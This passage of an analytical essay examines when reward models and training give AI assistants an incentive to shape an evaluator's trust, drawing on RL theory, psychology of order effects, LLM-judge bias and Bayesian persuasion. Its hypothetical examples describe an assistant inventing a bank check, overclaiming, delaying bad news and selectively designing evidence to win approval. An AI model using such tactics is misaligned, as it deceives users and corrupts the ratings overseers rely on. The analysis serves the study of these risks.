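Oberman's main numerical case sets α to 1, c to 0.1, η to 0.01 and δ to 0. The patience threshold is then 0.1/0.11, or about 0.909. With a discount factor of 0.95 and no limit on the number of rounds, one early cultivating message gains 0.19 and loses 0.1. The best policy cultivates for 64 rounds and stops when reliance reaches about 0.47.

If reliance returns to zero after every session, a cultivating message in the first round of a 15-round session can raise approval only in the 14 rounds that follow. The total gain is 0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴), or about 0.097, which is less than the 0.1 lost by sending the message. A 16th round raises the gain to about 0.102. The best policy therefore cultivates in the 16-round session but never in the 15-round one, although the system, the person and the reward are the same in both.

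The best possible policy switches sharply at this point, but a real system would probably not change its behaviour exactly there. At 16 rounds the net gain is only 0.002, on a total discounted approval of about 11.2 if a full answer earns 1 per round, and noise in training would easily hide it. But the gain grows quickly with session length. In a session of 30 rounds, like the café owner's original one, the best policy under the same formulas is to cultivate in the first 12 rounds, for a gain of about 0.26 on a total of 15.7. A developer who tested only short sessions could miss an incentive that matters in long ones.

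Oberman chose these values to make a clear example and did not measure them. The model also assumes, pessimistically, that reliance depends only on how much a message cultivates it, not on how good the advice is. In practice, good answers earn trust too. If the model included this, only the difference between the rates at which cultivating and answering build reliance would count in favour of cultivating, and the threshold would rise.

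The result does not require a learned model of anyone's beliefs. Oberman assumes that approval rises with reliance, and any system that maximises that approval over enough rounds has an incentive to influence the overseer, whether or not any part of it estimates ε. The result therefore shows when influence increases total approval, but not that a state-tracking reward model is the cause.

### What early shaping depends on

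Shaping a person's impressions early pays off only if enough steps follow. Carroll and colleagues, who devised the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, prove a general version of this. In their theorem, a person can be in one of two states of mind, and the system can move them from the first to the second but not back. If the best average rating achievable after the move is higher than the best achievable without it, then over a sufficiently long horizon, every policy that maximises the sum of the person's ratings will make the move, however much it lowers the ratings at the start.

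How the system discounts later rewards matters as much as the number of steps. In the Charger task, where an agent must build up a battery before collecting treasure, Early and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99. A reward 50 steps away then keeps about 60 per cent of its value, compared with about 8 per cent at Oberman's 0.95. An agent that discounted that heavily would have much less reason to spend half its time charging.

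A longer horizon can also discourage influence. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a recommender system can show clickbait, which attracts clicks but makes users lose trust in the recommendations. A system that looks only one step ahead always chooses clickbait, while one with a longer horizon avoids it. Whether shaping scores higher than honesty therefore depends heavily on whether the person finds out. In the four-message example, suppose the owner learns after message two that nobody checked the bank statements, and their impression drops to 0.3, the true quality of the first message. The shaping policy's total falls to 2.48, below the honest policy's 2.70. If the owner learns this only after message three, the shaping policy's total is 2.76, which is still higher. An accurate state-tracking model would include such drops, and could make honesty score higher in conversations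 where lies are usually discovered.

Training on single replies is not guaranteed to stop a model from giving up reward now to gain more later. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a small game in which an agent repeatedly cooperates or defects. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. They set the discount factor to zero, so the agent should ignore the next round and defect, and with an ordinary learning algorithm it did.

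They then added population-based training, which trains several agents side by side and regularly replaces the weakest with copies of the strongest. Many agents now learned to cooperate, although the rewards had not changed. By the time the procedure compared the agents, those that had cooperated were collecting the benefits, so it selected them. A developer who trains on single replies but chooses between candidate models by how users rate whole conversations could similarly bring back the incentive to shape users' impressions.

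Q-learning, a standard algorithm, also failed in three of five runs without any such selection, and kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Krueger and colleagues' explanation is that an agent that cooperates now has usually cooperated in the previous round too, so the algorithm credits the present choice with a reward that came from the previous one. Training could reinforce regular overclaiming in the same way, if it credits an assistant's latest message with trust that earlier ones created.

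Shaping impressions early is also worthwhile only if they last. In Oberman's numerical case, answering is the best policy throughout if reliance fades by more than about 4.7 per cent per round. If it fades by 10 per cent or more, cultivating is never worthwhile, however patient the system is. The four-message example assumes very persistent impressions, since three mediocre messages lower the owner's opinion only from 1.0 to about 0.80. How long real impressions last would have to be measured. In deployment, developers could also regularly wipe the system's memory, so that it has less time to benefit from early impressions, or limit how much weight its advice carries.

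Oberman may overstate the loss from shaping by assuming that every cultivating message immediately loses some approval, c. If c were zero, the patience threshold would be zero and cultivating would always be worthwhile. An invented bank check takes no work and makes the message look better immediately. In the four-message example, it raises the first rating from 0.60 to 0.75, and the losses come only later, through weaker messages. Even a policy that looked only one reply ahead would favor such a lie, and the trust it creates is an added benefit. Honest work that happens to build trust is a separate case because it sacrifices no quality that must be made up later.

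The early penalty can also disappear if the evaluator judges everything at the end. When Bob rates each step as it happens, he strongly dislikes the first conspiracy theory. Carroll and colleagues point out that if only Bob's final opinion counts, converting him is the best policy even when there is just one step, because he gives no rating before his views change. They consider standard RLHF similar, since people compare a language model's outputs after reading them.

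Finally, the policy has to try shaping during training and be rewarded for it. The agents in the Charger task began by choosing every action at random, and the random share fell to 5 per cent over the first half of training, so they were bound to enter the charging zone at some point. A language model, however, doesn't start from random text, and it can only learn to invent a bank check if it sometimes does so during training.

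Training may reinforce shaping even if the policy rarely attempts it. In the multi-turn training of Baldo and colleagues, a policy produces a group of 16 conversations from the same starting point, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose one of the 16 is the shaping conversation from the example and the others are honest. The average total is about 2.72, so the shaping conversation is 0.32 above it and each honest one is 0.02 below. Training then makes the false claim more likely. With the memoryless scores, all 16 would tie, so this comparison would not change the policy. Neither reward model could reinforce the false claim if no conversation contained it. But Baldo and colleagues' main training runs generate 512 samples in each of 200 steps, so in a run of that size, a behaviour that initially appears once in a thousand samples would occur about a hundred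 times.

The effect of training also depends on the model's ability. Krueger and colleagues built a simulated news service in which recommendations change readers' interests and affect which readers stay. Population-based training led to larger changes in the audience, but only among recommenders that predicted clicks with more than about 60 per cent accuracy. Weaker recommenders changed the audience less than those trained without it. Finding no manipulation in a weak model is therefore poor evidence that the incentive is absent.

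### Whether tracking creates the incentive or reveals it

A defender of state-tracking reward models can object that the incentive to shape impressions already existed. If owners give higher ratings after a strong first impression, then shaping impressions raises ratings. On this view, an accurate model only captures that effect and isn't to blame for the incentive.

Krueger and colleagues define terms that are useful in this dispute. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is hidden if the learning process would not lead the system to that behaviour, even with plenty of training and capacity, and revealed if it would. The system pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. In their game, the incentive to cooperate was present from the start, and population-based training revealed it. If performance means the owner's ratings, the defender is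 right that the incentive to shape is present under either reward model. In the four-message example, it is hidden under the memoryless model and revealed under the state-tracking model.

A weakness of this comparison is that Krueger and colleagues changed the learning algorithm and kept the measure of performance fixed, whereas a developer who changes the reward model changes the quantity that the policy maximises. If the reward model leaves out the effect of trust, gaining trust does not increase the policy's reward, whatever real owners would have done. In Oberman's terms, this sets α to zero, so cultivating is not worthwhile however patient the policy is. Tracking can therefore give a policy trained only against a reward model an incentive that it would not otherwise have had.

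But removing a reward model's memory does not reliably remove the effect of trust. Suppose a developer trains a memoryless model on the total ratings of many sessions like the two in the example. It has no estimate of the owner's impression, but sessions that open with a claimed bank check receive higher totals, and it can attribute the whole difference to the opening message. It can then match the totals for these sessions exactly, in which case it scores the shaping policy higher by the same 3.04 to 2.70. The memoryless model that produced a tie did so because it scored apparent quality, which a model trained on session totals would not necessarily learn to do.

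Ratings of individual messages can mislead a memoryless model in another way. In the example, the weak messages that follow the false claim average a rating of 0.76, while the better messages in the same positions of the honest conversation average 0.70. If weak messages in the training data always follow a false claim, as could easily happen when the data come from a policy that already overclaims, the model may learn to score them above the better ones. If messages of both qualities appeared in random order after both kinds of opening, the effect of the impressions would average out, and a model that scored openings separately from later messages would return to a tie. This protection comes from the design of the data, as it does when raters compare two final replies to the same conversation.

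A memoryless model can give a trust-building message a fixed bonus, but it can't represent a message that is valuable only if the assistant later asks for something that requires trust. The Charger task has this structure, since charge is worthless without treasure. A model that tracks state or reads the entire conversation can represent the whole plan.

The defender's argument is therefore strongest against people who think ignoring beliefs solves the problem. It's weaker as a defence of tracking, because hiding an incentive can be useful. Krueger and colleagues suggest hiding the incentive to manipulate users from a recommender system, and point out that people's preferences could still change in response to good arguments. They also warn that if developers don't know what is hiding the incentive, a seemingly harmless change to training can reveal it.

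Explicit tracking of the overseer's beliefs can make a difference even when the final reward stays the same. In long conversations, a policy has to learn which of its messages earned the result. The method of Baldo and colleagues gives every reply in a conversation the same credit, whether or not it helped. Such credit can also spread to text that isn't scored. In their creative-writing experiment, the reward model scored only the finished stories, yet the share of the policy's private reasoning that named the online forum the prompts came from rose from 1 to 59 per cent.

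Zhu and colleagues use tracking to assign credit more precisely. After each message, their training method measures how much the two numbers that track the simulated user's distress and trust have improved. Messages that improved them more than the conversation's average receive extra credit, and the others lose some. These adjustments add up to zero over the conversation, so they only move credit between messages.

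This turn-by-turn credit accounted for most of the model's improvement, and without it training stalled after about 80 steps. When the researchers added the same credit without balancing it to zero, the model reached only +10.0, less than half the full method's score. In the terms of Krueger and colleagues, the final reward had already revealed the incentive to improve the user's state, and the tracked numbers helped the policy pursue it. The experiment was about emotional support and did not test for manipulation, but the method would work the same way if the trust were undeserved. A message that won the café owner's confidence with a false claim would receive credit at once, so the policy would not have to infer its value from ratings many messages later.

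Tracking can also help a policy decide when to stop. Oberman's best policy cultivates until reliance reaches a certain level, which seems to require knowing the current level. Counting messages would be enough if everyone responded in the same way, but evaluators differ. One café owner may trust the assistant after a single confident claim, while another remains doubtful after ten. An agent that receives the estimated state, as in the set-up of Early and colleagues, can keep working on the doubtful owner and stop working on the trusting one. A language model can infer some of an owner's trust from what they write, so the estimate matters most when their words reveal little.

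## Whether early impressions carry over into later judgements

The café owner's first impression in the four-message example was very persistent, but real evaluators may forget faster. Psychologists study this by giving people the same information in different orders. A primacy effect occurs when early items weigh more in the final judgement, and a recency effect when later items do. *Learning about causal relations that change over time* recounts a classic primacy finding, that people judge a person more favourably if they hear the good traits before the bad ones rather than after. Many other experiments have found recency, and researchers have tried to work out when each effect occurs.

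### The belief-adjustment model

The psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed an influential answer in 1992, the belief-adjustment model. A person starts from their current belief, S, which lies between 0 and 1, and adjusts it for each new item of evidence:

Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ × (s(xₖ) − R)

Here s(xₖ) is the value the person gives to item k, R is the reference point they compare it with, and wₖ is the weight of the adjustment. When the items speak for or against some claim, R is zero and s runs from −1 to +1. The weight is then proportional to the current belief, Sₖ₋₁, for an item against the claim, and to 1 − Sₖ₋₁ for an item in its favour. Ibrahim and Shehata, in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, describe this as a contrast or surprise effect, in which bad news lowers a belief more and good news raises it less the higher the belief already is.

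Suppose the claim is that the assistant's forecast is reliable, and the café owner's belief in it starts at 0.5. One message points out a mistake in the payroll figures, which counts for the claim with strength 0.4. Another misstates the rent, which counts against it with the same strength. If the good message comes first, the belief rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70 and then falls to 0.70 − 0.70 × 0.4 = 0.42. If the bad message comes first, the belief falls to 0.30 and then rises to 0.58. In both orders, the belief ends up shifted from 0.5 in the direction of the later message. The gap between the two results, 0.16, is the product of the two strengths and is the same for any starting belief.

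*A quantum probability model of causal reasoning* (2012) describes an experiment by Bergus and colleagues in which 315 physicians estimated the probability that a woman had an infection. Her history and physical examination pointed towards infection, while her laboratory results pointed away from it. Some physicians saw the history and examination first, and others saw the laboratory results first.

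| Order | Start | After first item | After second item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Café owner: good message, then bad | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Café owner: bad message, then good | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Physicians: history and examination, then laboratory | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Physicians: laboratory, then history and examination | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.59 |

The formula fits these physicians' estimates fairly well. In the first order, their estimates imply a strength of about 0.33 for the history and 0.35 for the laboratory results. With the evidence in the other order, the same strengths give estimates of 0.44 and then 0.63, close to the 0.44 and 0.59 that the physicians reported. But a later study of 291 mock jurors, described in the same paper, found that a rival model based on quantum probability fitted order effects better than two earlier models. The belief-adjustment formula is a useful approximation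 but may not be the right theory.

Hogarth and Einhorn expected recency when people update their judgement after every item, as in the table. When people judge only at the end of a short and simple series, they expected primacy, because people anchor on the first items and then make a single adjustment for the rest that is too small. In complex tasks, such as deciding a legal case, they expected recency even when people judge only at the end, since people save effort by updating as they go. In long series they expected a shift towards primacy, as people tire or their beliefs harden. A thirty-message session about a café's finances is both complex and long, so the last two predictions conflict.

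*Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) notes that order should make no difference if all the evidence points the same way. A policy whose messages all impress the owner therefore ends up with the same trust whatever order it sends them in. But it can still get higher ratings along the way by sending the most impressive message first.

### How the predictions fared

*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports a recency effect when the evidence conflicted, meaning that later items influenced judgements more than earlier ones. The effect was larger when the conflicting items were further apart in value, as would be expected if it depends on the product of their strengths. Training meant to help participants understand the task did not remove the effect.

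A more recent test is directly relevant to how developers collect ratings. Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, gave 159 people a criminal case with four items of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence. Some judged the probability of guilt after every item, and others only after each set of four. Those who judged every item gave an average final probability of 0.67 when the prosecution came last and 0.48 when the defence did. Among the others, order made no reliable difference, although Hogarth and Einhorn had predicted a recency effect there too. In a second study, 93 people judged the first set item by item and the second set as a whole, and the order effect was again too small to detect (61 per cent against 55). Qiao and Lagnado suggest that people who judge at the end fit all the evidence into one coherent story, in which order matters less.

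Participants gave early evidence no extra weight, whether they judged item by item or made a single overall judgement. The first format resembles an owner rating every reply, and the second resembles an owner giving the whole session one mark.

One explanation for recency is that people give too little weight to what they already believe. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* models this with a version of Bayes' rule that underweights the prior belief at each step. The discount applies again with every new item, so the oldest items lose the most influence. If each step kept 90 per cent of the previous belief's weight, the first of thirty messages would retain about 5 per cent of its influence by the end. In Oberman's numerical case, deliberately building reliance stopped being worthwhile at this same rate of fading, 10 per cent per step.

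Other findings suggest that early impressions persist. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an experiment in which students acting as jurors gave a tentative verdict, which then influenced their final one. The paper also reviews evidence that early information can narrow people's attention and change how they interpret what follows. This process differs from the weighting in Hogarth and Einhorn's formula and is harder to undo, because it weakens the later evidence that might correct the impression. Asking the owner for a rating at message four could therefore help to fix the level of trust that the rating was supposed to measure.

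Experiments on judging causes have found both primacy and recency effects. *Primacy in causal strength judgments* describes one in which people rated a symptom as more strongly related to a disease when the supporting cases came last, while a similar experiment on covariation found primacy. The two effects can also occur together. *Adaptation to recent outcomes attenuates the lasting effect of initial experience* reports that in a game of inflating virtual balloons, the first rounds had a lasting effect on players' risk-taking, but recent outcomes weakened it.

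Choosing among several options is a slightly different task. *Serial-position effects in preference construction* (Canic and Pachur, 2014) reports that people prefer options they meet early or late in a sequence to those in the middle. In the paper's simulations of one explanation, early options had a sizeable advantage only when the sequence was fairly short or the simulated chooser had a strong bias towards keeping its current favourite.

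### Anchors and endings

Anchoring, the pull of an early value on later judgements, is among the best-known findings in psychology. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard demonstration by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw 10 estimated 25 per cent, and those who saw 65 estimated 45 per cent.

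*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) defines an anchoring index as the difference between the logarithms of the two estimates divided by the difference between the logarithms of the two anchors. The index is 0 if the anchor has no effect and 1 if estimates rise in full proportion to it. For the wheel it is about 0.31, a large effect for a number that everyone could see was random. Kapetanovic and colleagues add that anchoring has replicated in courtroom sentencing, negotiation and property valuation, and that expertise, incentives and awareness of the bias do not remove it.

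An assistant could supply such an anchor by saying at the start that its forecasts are usually within 3 per cent of the true figure. The wheel experiment shows that an irrelevant number can move a judgement, but its participants gave their estimates straight after the wheel stopped. It therefore doesn't show that the effect would last through twenty-nine further messages, each of which gives the owner something more relevant to judge by.

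The peak-end rule, which the holiday planner in an earlier example could exploit, concerns how people remember an experience as a whole. Moon, Melhart and colleagues (2026) cite evidence in *PREFAB* that the rule strongly affects how people label their own emotions after the event, and they base an annotation method on it. Players watch a recording of their game and label their emotional state only around predicted turning points, and software fills in the rest. In a study with 25 participants, this reduced mental and physical workload without lowering the quality of the labels. The result is encouraging for the method but supports the rule only indirectly.

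If evaluators rate a session once, from memory, and the end affects their rating most, a policy gets more reward by shaping the end than the opening. It might finish with a confident summary that makes the work seem more thorough than it was, or answer an awkward question early so that the last few messages are pleasant. An invented bank check in message four would then affect the rating mostly if it was the high point of the session.

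But giving extra weight to the end isn't always a bias. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) compares two short clips of a car near a brick wall. One ends just before a bad crash, and in the other the car escapes with a scrape. Adding up the rewards within each clip favours the car that is about to crash, because the scrape is penalised and the crash hasn't happened yet. Knox and colleagues instead score each clip by how far its decisions fall short of the best available ones. In simple cases, this score takes into account how good the situation is at the start and at the end. It predicted human preferences better than the sum did. The café owner likewise has good reason to care most about the last version of the forecast, because that is the version the owner will use.

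### A first impression of a self-driving car

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested whether a first impression of an AI system changes the preferences people later give as training feedback. They recruited 259 people online and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group first watched a simulated self-driving car obey the traffic laws, avoid obstacles and overtake a slower car. Another watched the car drift across lanes and crash. The control group saw no video.

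Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving. In each pair, one clip showed a faster drive that could end badly if the car executed it imperfectly, and the other showed a slower drive with more room for error. The researchers excluded many participants who failed attention checks and balanced the groups at 46 people each. They analysed only the answers given with extremely high confidence.

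People who had seen the crash preferred the cautious clips more strongly than those who had seen the competent drive (p = 0.015). The effect size, Cliff's delta, was 0.31. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who saw the crash was therefore 31 percentage points more likely than the other to have given the more cautious answers. Dandekar and colleagues call this a small effect. Neither group differed reliably from the control group, so it is unclear whether the good impression or the bad one made the difference.

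The impression changed both how much people approved and which behaviour they wanted. This can be reasonable, because a narrow road along a cliff suits a skilled driver but not a clumsy one. Dandekar and colleagues propose that people rate an action by how well they expect the agent to carry on afterwards, and they show in a simulated grid world that wrong expectations can make the trained agent perform worse. When a simulated evaluator assumed flawless execution but half of the agent's moves were subject to random noise, the trained agent averaged −8.45 points, compared with −7.36 when the evaluator knew about the noise.

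An agent could use the same mechanism to shape the evaluator's impression of it. If it drives impeccably while the evaluator is forming an opinion, it may win approval for faster and riskier driving later. The evaluator has learned something true if the early driving is typical of the agent's ability, but if the agent drives that well only at the start, the evaluator will approve manoeuvres that the agent cannot safely perform. In the experiment, one short video created an impression that was still detectable in the average of the answers that followed. The researchers did not report whether the effect faded between the first pair and the fifteenth.

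### Models as judges

The order of information also affects language models that act as evaluators. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini mostly preferred whichever of two answers came first on 21 of 29 questions, which is unlikely to be chance. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which could be chance. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports that judges that handle images as well as text also show this position bias, to widely varying degrees. Position bias makes comparisons less fair, but it gives a policy little to exploit as long as the developer decides which answer appears first. Carry-over from earlier steps is more dangerous because the policy helps create those steps.

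Kapetanovic and colleagues studied one form of carry-over, in which the judge sees a score from an earlier round. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the scoring guide. In another, it also labelled the text as a revision and included the attempt number and a "prior score", which the researchers had drawn at random from below the pass mark of 4. Each text was the same across conditions, so the judges should have ignored the prior score.

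The average score fell for seven of the eight models. The drop ranged from 0.03 points for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.71 for Claude-4.5-Sonnet, and was 0.41 for GPT-4.1. The share of texts that passed fell by 14 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 22 for Claude. The researchers also tested 222 real marketing messages that an earlier model had misclassified. GPT-4.1 corrected 22 per cent of these mistakes when the prompt left out the earlier, wrong label, and 11 per cent when the prompt included it.

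These results show that a bad early score can lower later ones, but the researchers did not test whether a good one raises them. It is also unclear how much the size of the early score matters. On a creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 gave nearly the same lower score whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9, as if the presence of a failed attempt had made it stricter. On a summarisation task, its score rose by about 0.27 points for each extra point in the prior score. A policy could benefit from a higher early score only if later scores rise with it, as they did on the summarisation task.

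Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, tested twelve models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as judges that assess many items in one long conversation. The models answered yes or no to questions such as whether a piece of code was ready for use. Each item appeared either alone or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier items whose verdicts were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly mixed. In 15 per cent of the combinations tested, the most common verdict after such a history differed from the most common verdict without one. The standardised effect was small overall (0.17), but larger where a model's answers had been inconsistent without a history (0.36) than where they had always been the same (0.15).

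It is harder to accept Temkit's conclusion that history pulls judges towards the prevailing answer and, on the whole, towards "no". By the paper's own definition of its score, "no" became about 11 percentage points less likely after mostly negative histories, and "yes" became about 5 points more likely after mostly positive ones. In a follow-up on the probabilities of the first word, two models also leaned more towards "yes" after either kind of history. The study is therefore good evidence that earlier verdicts affect later ones, but poor evidence that positive verdicts make later positive verdicts more likely.

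Five earlier items shifted the judges' verdicts about as much as fifty did, although in the follow-up the verdicts of one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, kept drifting as the number rose from five to fifty. Five one-sided verdicts had the same effect whether they were at the beginning of a fifty-item history, at the end, or spread throughout it. The judges did not discount old evidence as people tend to, presumably because the whole conversation remained in their context.

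In both studies the carry-over came from earlier verdicts or scores, not from a policy's attempts to win trust. Both used models that developers have since superseded. In Temkit's tests, larger models were only somewhat less susceptible. The kind of task does not reliably predict susceptibility, as code review showed the weakest effect in the study by Kapetanovic and colleagues and the strongest in Temkit's. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) finds that judges can still favour a conclusion suggested to them in advance even when they have tools to check things for themselves.

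### What a realistic evaluator state would look like

The evidence fits the idea that human evaluators who rate each reply keep a running impression, in which new messages gradually displace old ones. The four-message example used such a rule for every message except the first, which set the owner's impression outright. If the first message instead moves the impression by 20 per cent, like the others, the shaping policy still scores higher, but its lead shrinks from 0.34 to about 0.05. The case for putting heavy effort into the opening therefore depends on first impressions carrying extra weight. Research on personality traits suggests that they can, but most of the step-by-step experiments suggest otherwise.

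When an impression fades, the incentive to shape it remains, but its timing changes. Under the 20 per cent rule, a message's total influence is the sum of its contributions to the owner's impression before each later message. In a thirty-message session, this total is about 1.0 for message one, 0.89 for message twenty and 0.2 for message twenty-nine. A policy would therefore gain nearly as much from boosting the owner's trust in the middle of the session as at the start, and would have to keep doing so. If the first message set the impression outright, its total would be about 5. If there were a single mark at the end, based on the final impression, the last message would count most and the first would count for almost nothing.

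Memoryless reward models don't capture these differences. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, spread credit for a result evenly across the steps of a sequence. If evaluators judged mainly by the ending, this method would credit the opening steps for approval that came from the final ones.

The state should also respond differently to good and bad news. Hogarth and Einhorn's weight for good news, 1 − S, works like the headroom in Oberman's model of reliance, but their weight for bad news grows with S. A mistake of strength 0.4 lowers a belief of 0.5 by 0.20 and a belief of 0.9 by 0.36. A policy that has inflated the owner's trust therefore loses more of it when the owner discovers a lie. If people resemble Temkit's judges, carry-over is likely to be strongest where the owner can't easily check. The owner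 can spot an arithmetic error in the forecast whatever they think of the assistant, but may accept an assumption about next summer's trade on trust alone.

A state-tracking reward model needs to represent a model judge differently from a person. A few earlier verdicts can have nearly the full effect on a model judge, and their age hardly matters, so its response to history may be more like a switch than a slowly fading impression. If developers fit a single reward model of this kind to ratings from both people and models, it may describe neither well. It could teach the policy to keep renewing an impression that a model judge would have retained anyway, or to rely on an early success that a person has forgotten.

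## What persuasion over several messages can achieve

Whoever decides what an evaluator learns can influence that evaluator, even one who reasons perfectly. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, worked out how far such influence can go. In their theory, a sender chooses what information to produce, and a receiver updates by Bayes' rule and then acts. The theory is a useful starting point because it separates what a policy could gain by exploiting an evaluator's biases from what it could gain if the evaluator had none.

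### The prosecutor and the judge

In their example, 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge wants the correct verdict and so convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. At exactly 0.5 the judge has no preference, and is assumed to convict. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but he must by law report the full outcome, and the judge knows how the investigation works.

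With no investigation, the judge always acquits. An investigation that settles every case leads to convictions 30 per cent of the time. The prosecutor does best with a test that implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 1,000 defendants, that is all 300 of the guilty and 300 of the 700 innocent. An implicated defendant is therefore guilty with probability 0.5, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The judge ends up convicting 60 per cent of all defendants, despite knowing that 70 per cent of all defendants are innocent.

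The only limit on the prosecutor is that the judge's beliefs must average to the starting belief of 0.3. Here the judge ends up at 0.5 in 60 per cent of cases and at 0 in the other 40 per cent, and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. A higher conviction rate is impossible, because if the judge believed in guilt with probability 0.5 or more in over 60 per cent of cases, the average would exceed 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that some investigation can produce any distribution of beliefs that meets this condition.

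The judge does not benefit from the test. Following it gives the right verdict 70 per cent of the time, with 400 correct acquittals and 300 correct convictions in 1,000 cases, but acquitting everyone would be right just as often.

Suppose that 30 per cent of an assistant's forecasts are sound, and that a café owner gives a thumbs up to any forecast that seems at least 50 per cent likely to be sound. The assistant picks a check that all the sound forecasts and three in seven of the unsound ones will pass, and truthfully reports the result. Half the forecasts that pass are sound, so the owner approves them all. The assistant gets a thumbs up 60 per cent of the time without making a false statement, so a search for lies in the transcripts would find nothing.

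This gain depends on how the owner rates forecasts. If the owner instead gave each forecast a score equal to the probability that it was sound, the average score would be 0.3 whichever check the assistant chose. More generally, a sender gains by choosing the evidence only if the reward is a nonlinear function of the receiver's belief. Here, the reward jumps at the threshold for a thumbs up.

### Why a series of messages adds nothing in the rational case

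The prosecutor could replace his test with two weaker ones, each of which implicates every guilty defendant and about 65 per cent of the innocent ones. After one incriminating result, the judge's belief is about 0.40. After two, it is 0.5, and the judge again convicts 60 per cent of defendants. Azrieli and Das (2025) explain in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* that if the receiver is rational, a single message can always replace a series of messages and lead to the same final beliefs equally often, even if the sender chooses each message in the series based on the earlier ones.

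So a single sender gains nothing from the order of its messages if the evaluator updates rationally, knows how the policy chooses its messages, and judges once at the end. A state-tracking reward model that accurately described such an evaluator would give the policy no reason to prefer one order to another. Each of these conditions can fail in practice.

### Ratings that arrive along the way

In Ely's *Beeps* (2017), the receiver acts continuously. A worker stops working to check for email once the probability that a message has arrived reaches a threshold. The principal, who wants the worker to keep working, can see the inbox and decides when the computer beeps.

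Suppose emails arrive at random, on average one an hour, and the threshold is 0.5. If the computer never beeps, the worker grows more suspicious that an email has arrived and stops after about 42 minutes. If it beeps as soon as an email arrives, the worker knows during any silence that none has arrived, and continues for 60 minutes on average. The best policy, which Ely derives, is to stay silent until the worker's belief reaches the threshold and then send messages that hold it there. One way to do this is to beep 42 minutes after the first email arrives. Once the first 42 minutes have passed, continued silence means that no email had arrived as of 42 minutes ago, which keeps the belief at exactly 0.5. The worker continues for about 102 minutes on average.

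The worker is fully rational and knows about the delay. Timing helps the principal because the principal benefits from every minute of work and the facts keep changing. An assistant that earns a rating for every message could gain in the same way by reporting problems in the books late, as long as the owner's occasional doubts stay just below the level that would make the owner open the accounts.

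A sender can also use future information as a reward. Tomala and colleagues (2024) study a principal who can motivate an agent only with information. The best policy recommends the principal's preferred action and rewards the agent with information in the next period, until the agent either knows the truth or would choose that action anyway. *Learning to Design Information* (2026) finds that a designer facing repeated decisions can sometimes do better than by repeating the best one-period scheme. The receiver follows the recommendations because the designer withholds all further information if the receiver disobeys. In training, the equivalent would be an assistant that holds back the useful part of an analysis until the owner has approved the rest. This tactic requires an evaluator who cares about what comes next, so it applies more to a user with a real task than to someone rating a finished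 transcript.

The sender and receiver need not have conflicting interests. In *Dynamic Information Design with Diminishing Sensitivity Over News* (Duraj and He, 2019), the receiver feels pleased or disappointed whenever their expectations change, and two small pieces of good news feel better than one large piece. The sender wants only to maximise the sum of the receiver's feelings over time.

Suppose a rise of size x in the receiver's hope feels like +√x, and a fall of the same size feels like −√x. The receiver thinks there is an even chance of a good outcome, but the sender knows the outcome will be bad. If the sender says nothing, the receiver's hope eventually falls from 0.5 to 0, which feels like −0.71. If the sender first raises the hope to 0.6 with a misleading hint, the receiver feels +0.32 and later −0.77, for a total of −0.46, which is better than −0.71. If losses hurt five times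 as much as equal gains please, this lie no longer improves the total, and Duraj and He show that strong enough loss aversion can make good news credible again. With little or no loss aversion, a receiver who understands the sender's temptation to give false hope learns nothing useful from the sender before the outcome arrives.

This matters for the emotional-support systems described earlier, which are rewarded for improving a simulated user's mood. A reward that adds up a person's reactions over a conversation can favour giving false hope, even when the developer cares about that person.

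### Receivers whose updating depends on order

De Clippel and Zhang (2022), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, extended the one-message theory to many kinds of biased updating. Azrieli and Das then asked what several messages add. Their main example is a receiver who moves only part of the way from the old belief to the one Bayes' rule gives.

Suppose a receiver starts at 0.5 and, after each signal, moves only halfway to the belief a rational receiver would hold. It gets two conflicting signals, each of which is right 75 per cent of the time. A rational receiver would end at 0.5 in either order, but this receiver ends at about 0.49 if the favourable signal comes first and 0.51 if it comes last. The sender can therefore gain a tiny amount by choosing the order of the signals, and can gain more by choosing when to stop.

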